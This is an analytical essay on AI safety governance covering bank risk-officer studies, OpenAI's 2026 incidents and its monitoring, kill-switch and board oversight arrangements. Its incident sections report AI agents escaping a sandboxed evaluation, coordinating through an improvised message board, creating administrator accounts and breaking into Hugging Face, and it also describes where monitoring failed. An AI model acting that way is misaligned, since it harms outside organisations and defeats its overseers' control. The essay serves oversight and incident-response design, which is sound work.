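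### Bank risk officers in the 2008 crisis

Banks allow comparisons between many organisations that went through the same crisis. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) recorded how 372 US banks were governed in 2006. They then measured each bank's share returns and return on equity (profit relative to shareholders' capital) during the crisis, which they dated from July 2007 to December 2008.

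Aebi and colleagues found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than the other banks in their sample, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse. Both differences were statistically significant, though not necessarily large. Most of the other risk management arrangements they tested had no significant relationship with performance. The reporting line seems to have mattered more than whether a bank had a risk officer or a risk committee.

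Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli reached a compatible result in a study of 74 large US bank holding companies, which they circulated in 2011 and revised for publication in 2013. They combined five measures, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, into an index of how strong and independent a bank's risk management was. According to Aebi and colleagues' summary of the 2011 version, banks that scored high in 2006 held fewer of the risky mortgage securities behind the crisis, had a smaller share of bad loans, had less downside risk in 2007 and 2008, and earned better returns for the risk they took.

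| Study | Sample | Measure of independence | Result in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | 372 US banks | Whether the risk officer reports to the board or the chief executive | Significantly higher share returns and return on equity with a line to the board, significantly worse performance with a line to the chief executive |
| Ellul and Yerramilli, 2011 version | 74 large US bank holding companies | Index of five measures | Fewer bad loans, less downside risk and better risk-adjusted returns with a high score |

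Neither study shows that the reporting line caused the difference, because cautious banks may have been more likely to choose an independent risk officer. Suppose, for example, that the reporting line has no effect, and that half of all banks are cautious and lose 20% in a crisis while the other half are bold and lose 40%. If 80% of cautious banks and 20% of bold ones have a risk officer who reports to the board, the banks with that arrangement lose 24% on average and the others lose 36%. Independence would appear to reduce losses by 12 percentage points.

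Both research teams used governance data from before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused the reporting lines, but this does not rule out the problem described above. The sample of powerful risk officers was also fairly small, since only 49 of the 372 banks had one on the executive board.

Share returns are also an odd measure of safety. Aebi and colleagues cite a study by Erkens and colleagues of 296 financial firms in 30 countries, which found that firms with more independent boards had worse share returns in the crisis. This was partly because those boards raised more capital, which cost existing shareholders money but benefited the firms' lenders. An AI developer could similarly protect the public at its shareholders' expense.

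Banks can count their bad loans, but a frontier AI developer has no comparable figure for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. It also has no equivalent of the bank supervisors who can ask why managers ignored a risk officer. This makes it hard to say whether a separate reporting line for the safety team would matter less than at a bank, because nobody outside enforces it, or more, because staff have so little other protection.

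The bank research also suggests that independence is hardest to defend in good years. Before the crisis, banks earned returns on equity of around 30%, and Aebi and colleagues point out that a strong risk officer would have held those returns down. Investors might well have complained about the lower returns.

### Working in one team and reporting to another

The evidence from NASA and the banks supports giving safety staff independent funding and reporting lines while having them work closely with research and product teams day to day. A developer can achieve much of both by placing safety specialists in those teams and having someone outside the teams control the specialists' careers.

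| | Safety inside research | Separate safety department | Embedded specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they first see a model | During training | At the handover for testing | During training |
| Who directs daily work | Research lead | Head of safety | Research lead and head of safety together |
| Who sets pay and promotion | Research lead | Head of safety | Head of safety |
| Who controls the testing budget | Research lead | Head of safety | Head of safety |
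| Where an objection goes | Research lead | Head of safety, then the board | Both managers, then the board |

An embedded specialist would attend the training team's meetings and have access to its results. The research lead could comment on the specialist's work once a year, but the head of safety would decide pay and promotion. If the two managers disagreed about a concern, or both dismissed it, the specialist could take it to the board's safety committee without asking either of them. For this to work, the head of safety would have to report to someone outside research, because otherwise both reporting lines would lead to the same person in research.

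OpenAI could do this without giving up what Chen wanted from the reorganisation. The safety staff could stay in the research teams, where they would be involved in decisions earlier. Jain would report to an executive outside research on budgets, promotions and objections, and work with Glaese on everything else.

The arrangement has drawbacks. People with two bosses waste time when the bosses want different things. Specialists who spend all day with a research team may also come to share its enthusiasm and be reluctant to delay a friend's project. The head of safety can move people between teams to prevent this, but if specialists move every 18 months and need three months to learn each new project, the company loses a sixth of their time. A research lead who finds a specialist annoying can also stop inviting them to meetings, so specialists' right to see results and attend meetings should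 be in writing.

Standing apart would also not protect safety staff from their own department. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that he learned of it in a meeting with the head of safety. According to his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think.

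OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, Financial Express reports in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers deny leaking information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that internal policies for the investigation were still being developed while it was under way.

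Outsiders can't tell who is right, since OpenAI has not published its evidence. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other staff, because employees who don't know exactly what is forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it. A company must be able to fire someone who leaks secrets, whatever their job. But it could require a person outside both research and safety, perhaps a director on the board's safety committee, to examine the evidence before it dismisses anyone who tests or monitors its models. That person could at least tell the remaining staff whether the rule had been clear beforehand.

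Outside evaluators can also work inside a company while someone else decides their pay and promotion. According to Korbak and colleagues, Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company. An assessor who upsets a research lead still has a career elsewhere, and can compare what different developers do.

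But an evaluation group that depends on OpenAI for income, or for the access it needs, has a problem like that of NASA's field offices. It may hesitate to publish a finding that could lose it the next contract. OpenAI could reduce this risk by signing multi-year contracts, guaranteeing access in advance, and letting only the board's safety committee end the contracts early.

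## How does a warning become a decision to stop?

A safety alert usually goes to whoever is on call. That person may have minutes to make a decision that a release committee would discuss for weeks, and may not know whether the alert is real or who else has seen it. OpenAI staff had to decide whether to shut models down several times in 2026, when models in testing or training got around the restrictions on their internet access. In the summer, staff saw signs of trouble weeks before they shut the models down, and in September they took nearly three hours to do so.

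### From preparation to recovery

O'Brien and colleagues took their four-stage response from cybersecurity. Much of the work comes in the first stage, preparation, when the company works out what could go wrong, sets the triggers for action, builds the tools and decides who has the authority to use them. The company also agrees with customers on a fallback in case it has to interrupt the service.

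During monitoring, staff track what the model can do and how people use it, and pass anything worrying to someone who can act. Execution covers the decision to restrict the model and the steps that follow, such as telling the authorities and warning customers. During recovery, staff repair the model, restore the service and revise the plans based on what they learned.

The restrictions range from blocking one user to destroying the model, and O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to combine them. Filtering answers suits a model that might reveal the design of a biological weapon, because a single answer could do the damage. Capping the number of answers works better against misinformation, where the harm depends on volume.

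Having many small options between doing nothing and shutting a model down makes it easier to act early. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its limit on prompts, after which misuse follows. The manager of the security operations centre takes the problem to the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting. The company already has a playbook for users who stretch a model in dangerous ways. It brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts the restriction several months later, after identifying the attackers.

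Companies may still hesitate to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues list the risks to a company's reputation, finances and legal position, and point out that customers may depend on the model. A developer that withdraws a model as a precaution can also fall behind less cautious competitors.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote about released models that customers use through the developer's servers. The models in OpenAI's 2026 incidents were in research environments, so staff had no customers to restrict or warn. They had to end evaluations, cut network connections and lock away model weights. But they had similar reasons to hesitate, because stopping research is also expensive.

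### Two plans for one break-in

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. Its Frontier Governance Framework gives the safety plan a broad scope and notes that the cybersecurity plan may also cover some events OpenAI has to report to the authorities. Most events clearly belong under one plan, such as a stolen password under the cybersecurity plan or a chatbot encouraging self-harm under the safety plan, but a model that breaks into another company's computers is both a security and a safety matter.

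Security staff will want to know which accounts and machines the model reached and how to shut it out. Their work is nearly finished once they have fixed the vulnerability. Even then, safety staff will still want to know why the model broke in, whether other versions would do the same, and whether something in training encouraged it.

Separate plans can also lead both teams to underrate the same event. Suppose a model starts probing a company's internal network during a test. The security team rates this 2 out of 4 because no outsider is involved, and the safety team rates it 2 out of 4 because nobody has come to harm. Each rating is reasonable on that team's own scale, but both teams call an executive only at level 3, so no executive hears about the probing.

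### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment should have had no internet access, but the AI agents taking the test got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, because they guessed it might hold the answers.

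In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several earlier warning signs that staff had noticed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a shared software service to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

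This was an understandable mistake. Security staff mostly look for intruders, and there is no intruder if suspicious traffic turns out to come from the company's own hacking test. But the same discovery should have alarmed a safety researcher, because the agents were coordinating in a way nobody had set up or allowed.

Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked the shared service offline, and the next day responders opened a security incident. They found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. They shut it down, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and deployed fixes. On 6 July they told the service's maker about the flaw. Responders had found the message board eight days before they opened the incident, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about it or understand its significance. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity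 evaluations on 7 July.

A day later, agents were on the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did find the activity on OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion by then.

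OpenAI made the connection to the Hugging Face break-in partly by luck. On 19 July its monitoring tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which played no part in the break-in. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have worked out the connection anyway.

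Responders then acted quickly. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. That day they also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut much of the research network's access to the outside. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Shutting down the models themselves took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the family of research models had stopped, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version from the same family still running. A developer that wants to stop a model quickly needs an up-to-date list of every copy and where it runs.

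OpenAI describes a "whole-of-company response" in which teams reported to executive leadership and the company regularly briefed the board's Safety and Security Committee. Outsiders cannot tell from this account who gave each order to stop.

### The first pause and the 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed down more broadly. It said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra, the model OpenAI thought might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

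Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. The company gave both Hugging Face and Astra as reasons, but told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The Preparedness Framework already required a halt at the Critical threshold, but no published rule required one after a break-in, so it is hard to know whether OpenAI would have paused over Hugging Face alone.

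A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first. This was sensible, because otherwise the pause would also have delayed the research OpenAI needed to end it.

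OpenAI also changed how it monitors models and responds to alerts. Its monitoring had focused on employees' use of frontier models and on the main reinforcement learning runs, and had missed some other work in which models could use tools. In the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams together. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

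Paging the teams together would have helped in June, when responders needed someone who could see why a message board mattered. The 30-minute rule also makes pausing the default, so staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a run.

Pausing when an alert comes in is usually the right default. Suppose a six-hour pause costs $300,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and failing to stop a real breakout costs $30 million on average. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real, so a responder who waits until a breakout seems likely will wait far too long.

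On the same invented figures, 100 pauses a year for false alarms would still cost $30 million, as much as the breakout. That would add to the pressure Mengesha describes to relax standards, so a developer should track how many pauses were unnecessary and improve the detectors.

Monitoring is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the inference (running a model to produce output) that it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass this cost on to customers and did not say what share of its total computing it monitors. The total cost depends heavily on that share. At 20%, a company that spends $1 billion on inference would pay $100 million to monitor half of it and $20 million to monitor a tenth.

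OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it ran the replay, and a replay can't show whether the people on call would have stopped the run. In June, they investigated an alert and let the evaluation continue. Outside testers have also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

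### The second pause

An incident on 20 September tested the new arrangements. An agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this activity within 15 minutes, and a human responder started reviewing the alert three minutes later.

The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert, although the rule OpenAI had published a month earlier allowed 30 minutes.

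One possible explanation is that people trusted the automatic stop too much. Staff who expect a machine to halt any dangerous run may assume that a run still going is safe. A responder should therefore be able to see whether the automatic system checked the run and did not trigger a stop, or triggered one that failed.

| | July incident | September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | An internal team in May, OpenAI's security monitoring in June and July, Hugging Face on its own systems | OpenAI's model monitoring |
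| First response | Staff advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue | A responder reviewed the alert within minutes, but staff were unsure whether to stop the run |
| Time from internet access to the stop | About 12 days, from 8 to 20 July | Nearly three hours |
| What OpenAI paused | ExploitGym, research work that could run code, then the models responsible | The run, then other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
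| Harm outside OpenAI | A break-in at Hugging Face and use of other organisations' accounts | Unauthorised questions to a public chatbot |

The September incident did far less damage, but OpenAI responded with a broad pause. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause was to last until OpenAI had tested the system further and confirmed that it had closed the gap. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved.

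OpenAI responded this broadly because its safety case for the training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring had worked, but the first assumption was false. Other runs that relied on the same assumption had therefore lost part of their justification, even if their agents had done nothing wrong. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had fixed one service and restarted its evaluations two days after opening an incident.

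OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, reports that the company cited the pause as an example of a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. O'Brien and colleagues had described the same pressure for released models.

### Stopping a job from the centre

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Every job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job still has permission before it produces any output. When a researcher or a monitoring system orders a stop, the job stops receiving output within 35 seconds. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the delay comes from permissions that OpenAI stores temporarily to handle the large number of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate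 the delay.

After a stop, an experiment's program may keep running, but it can't get anything more from the model. The stop doesn't rely on the code for each experiment, which researchers write separately and often change. OpenAI built the control for research because its customer-facing systems were more centralised and already had ways of taking a model down.

If Control Room itself fails, no research job can use a model. This is the safer choice, but one fault could stop everyone's work. Researchers with a deadline would then want a way around the system, and OpenAI would need to make sure nobody could create one without approval.

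Control Room should prevent a repeat of the failed automatic stop. It won't help much if people can't decide, since the 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the instruction. If staff spent most of the two and a half hours arguing about whether to stop, a faster switch would have saved very little time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many of those stops were false alarms.

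### What to settle before the alert

OpenAI concludes in its technical report that AI agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The company is adding a procedure for misaligned models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan and keeping its cybersecurity plan. Two plans can work together if staff agree on five things in advance.

OpenAI is developing a severity scale that covers attempts to get around restrictions, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past other companies' security. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level requires.

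Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that an incident should begin as soon as a model intends or attempts something it shouldn't do, even if the attempt fails. An OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, nine weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Under Mowshowitz's rule, that attempt would have counted as an incident, and someone might have discovered the message board soon after it appeared.

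This could swamp responders, since failed attempts are presumably much more common than successful ones. A developer could give a single failed attempt a low rating and raise it if the behaviour is repeated or spreads to other agents. But it should be careful about how low it starts. When OpenAI tested new safeguards for its long-running model in July, it rated the misbehaviour that the safeguards missed low in severity. In one case, the model had tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments for no good reason.

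OpenAI plans to specify which teams must join the response to a misaligned model. A list of teams is useful, but teams that get the same alert may each assume that another is handling it. The simplest rule is that the first person to acknowledge the alert leads the response until someone else explicitly takes over.

OpenAI intends to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems, notify other organisations and approve a restart. Anyone on call should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should need approval from someone more senior, and preferably from someone on each team. The decision to resume evaluations on 7 July did more harm than the two-day interruption could have. After 20 July, OpenAI was more careful and reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

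In September OpenAI proposed that training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would help if the person on call were asleep, but it would not have changed the incident nine days earlier, when a reviewer responded within minutes. It would be safer to pause the run after 30 minutes unless a named person has recorded why it should continue, so that the run would also pause if the responder hesitated.

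Security staff want to wipe and rebuild a compromised machine quickly, while safety researchers need its records to understand what the model was trying to do. The files that OpenAI preserved in July helped both groups by revealing that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now recommends storing agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

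Responders also have to keep this material away from the models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July another internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to give itself administrator access.

After July, OpenAI created a test of how often models attack systems outside their assigned task. In early experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products reduced such attacks more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring for customers, but models in training and evaluation often run without those protections. Safe behaviour in a product is therefore weak evidence that the same model is safe in the laboratory.

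Developers use models to write training data and to grade other models' work, so a team could shut down every copy of a misaligned model and still pass some of its faults on to the next one. OpenAI now recommends keeping track of these uses so that staff can remove the results if a model turns out to be misaligned.

### Safety cases before training

OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September for deciding whether a reinforcement learning run should start. Before training, staff would write a safety case, and several senior leaders would review it, each with the power to veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. Control Room now supports part of this process by requiring every research job that uses agents to link to an approved safety case.

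Giving several reviewers a veto adds protection only if they think independently. If they all rely on the same engineer's assurance that a model can't reach the internet, a mistake by that engineer will probably mislead all of them. At least one reviewer should therefore check the main assumptions directly. OpenAI does some of this by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the training environment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*.

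The guidelines also hold the leaders of a training run accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to care about risks that would otherwise fall on someone else, but it could also tempt them to play down incidents. A company can reduce this temptation by judging them on how quickly they report and contain a problem, and by having someone outside the project rate its severity.

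OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new kinds of behaviour. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so releases to staff and customers go through separate reviews.

Mowshowitz thinks that following the guidelines in full would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would extend vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not held at only one level of management. He also worries that relying on a list of known dangers may miss the one that matters.

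Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, raises a more basic objection. He thinks OpenAI assumes that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. In his view, a company should train only if it can guarantee that it won't interfere with other people's systems, and any difficulty in doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could afford to pay for it and did, but he doesn't extend this to potentially catastrophic damage.

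Heelan's standard seems right for deliberate risks to companies that never agreed to take part in a test. But no developer could guarantee that nothing will go wrong, so a rule that demanded certainty would end this kind of training. Mowshowitz's condition is more practical for small accidents, and it would also make the developer bear more of the cost when it ignores a warning.

### What developers disclose afterwards

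Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines also includes reviewing each misalignment incident afterward and publicly disclosing what happened. These goals are voluntary and separate from the legal deadlines for reporting incidents to regulators.

By this standard, OpenAI did fairly well once it understood what had happened in July. It contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, told the public a day later, and published a detailed technical report within about five weeks. It disclosed the September incident within a week.

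But a promise to disclose quickly does not cover the time before a company recognises an incident. On 26 May, agents in a separate research project used other people's credentials to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later break-in, but an early warning would have given Hugging Face a chance to look for similar activity. A better target would count from when anyone at the company first sees a model using an outside system without permission, whether or not managers have called it an incident.

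After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Meta has also reported a model escaping its test environment. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

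Counts of published incidents are a poor way to judge which company is safer. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 of the cases come from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have had more incidents, or it may have looked harder and published more of what it found. METR also received two cases anonymously from companies, and warns that it can't rule out much more serious ones that developers missed or didn't disclose. If readers treat a high count as a sign that a company is dangerous, developers will have a reason to disclose fewer incidents.

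OpenAI has now described its procedures for stopping a model in more detail than Anthropic, Google or Meta has in the frameworks discussed earlier. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic can slow down, but weaker evidence that an alert would make it stop.

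Google's councils review a response plan when a model's test results reach an alert threshold, according to the 2025 overview *All the lab's AI safety plans*. A council can reasonably take days to decide what to do about a model that has become more capable than expected. But if a model is already inside another company's network, someone on call has to be able to stop it before the council meets.

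## What can a board see, and what can it stop?

Directors meet even less often than a release council, so they will almost never stop a misbehaving model at night themselves. They can judge whether executives are handling such cases well and intervene if not. To do this, they need powers, such as a right to delay a launch or dismiss the chief executive, and enough information to know when to use them. A company can grant the powers in a single document, but information is harder to secure because most of it reaches the board through the executives whose work the board is checking.

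### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had about as much formal power as a board can have, because they ran a nonprofit that controlled the company and no investor could vote them out. On 17 November they dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Employees protested and he returned five days later, as Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* recounts. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him then left the board.

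One of the three, Helen Toner, gave her account on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board had no warning of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. She also said Altman had on several occasions given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

According to Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, the board was discussing three changes to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, and Altman told the directors that the joint safety board with Microsoft had approved all of them. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. The same directors heard about the GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway.

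Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the company was disappointed Toner kept revisiting these issues. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. He also said that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. In his reply, he did not deny that the directors had learned of ChatGPT from Twitter. Altman said he disagreed with Toner's recollection.

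As with the test in India, perhaps staff didn't tell the board about ChatGPT because they didn't think of it as a launch. OpenAI released it as a "research preview", and few people there expected it to become a major product.

Witnesses returned to the subject in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman did not always tell the truth. A director who had voted to remove him also testified, Piedmont Exedra reported. The jury sided with Altman and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict covered only those claims, so it doesn't establish how well Altman had kept the directors informed.

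Even if Toner is right on every point, the directors used their power badly. They gave staff and investors hardly any explanation, and a board that has caught a few misstatements but lacks a full record will struggle to justify a step as drastic as dismissing the chief executive. Dismissal is also a clumsy response to doubts about a safety process. A board can take the much smaller step of holding up one model until the directors have seen the test results, without putting the whole company at risk.

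### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, and made it independent of management that September. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, where before it could only make recommendations. After the change, its members were Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

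OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit). The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the Group's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the restructuring, and each obtained commitments before agreeing not to object.

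The committee stayed with the Foundation. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee therefore doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) adds a contract between the Foundation and the Group that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. When the Group's own directors decide safety and security matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

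Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee met no resistance when it twice formally requested a delay. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that its requests for information or more data had held up a model on many other occasions. The committee may therefore affect releases more through these requests than through formal requests for a delay. Outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why.

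#### What the power covers

The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, before any release. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, so it could presumably have demanded safeguards for the test. But the strongest example of its powers in both agreements is halting a release, and neither mentions halting a training run or an evaluation. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly what counts as a safety and security decision. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant part of the contract.

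#### What the committee gets to see

Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and its committees, and he receives whatever the Group's directors receive. This prevents executives from telling one board more than the other, but not from withholding information from both. The leaders of OpenAI's incident response had not heard about the agents' message board by early July, so the directors probably hadn't either. The committee can also demand information, but it has to know what to ask for.

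A board needs staff to oversee a company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help with oversight, although it has hired people to give away money. The committee's members work part-time. If five directors each gave it one day a week, they would together work the hours of one full-time employee. The company they oversee has released several frontier models in a year.

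Under the California agreement, the Group must lend the Foundation whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could use this provision to get a few analysts of its own with access to test results and incident logs. Borrowed employees would still have careers at the company, so it would be better for the Foundation to hire at least some of the analysts itself.

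#### Who sits on both boards

When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents this as a way to avoid fragmented governance. The overlap also means a director could approve a launch date at one meeting and have to consider delaying it at another. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who later joined both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

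OpenAI had a year to ensure that a second director served only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer. His appointment seems to meet the commitment to Delaware, which requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. But California's version refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025. A newcomer probably serves the aim of greater independence better than an existing director who gave up a seat on the Group's board.

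Christiano is unlikely to accept reassurance easily. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also advised outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify, and it is sensible to judge the committee the same way.

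The Group must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for the first one to state when the committee has used its powers, what staff it has, and when it heard about each of this year's incidents. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He called it one of 80 known incidents and blamed it on a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

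### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic instead gave an outside body the power to elect some of its directors, and over time a majority of them. The company set up this body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares that carries the power. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Christiano was one of the first.

The trust can do very little about a single release. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could say so. They could also choose directors who would be stricter with the chief executive, but that could take months, and customers would have the model by then. The exception is when a Risk Report relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models, because such a report needs the trust's approval.

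Anthropic's arrangement looks better than OpenAI's at keeping overseers informed, because its trust receives each Risk Report along with the written internal criticism of it. The trust is therefore likely to learn of a reason to stop a release, but it can seldom act in time. OpenAI's committee can stop a release but may not learn of a reason to. Each company could adopt the stronger part of the other's arrangement without much difficulty.

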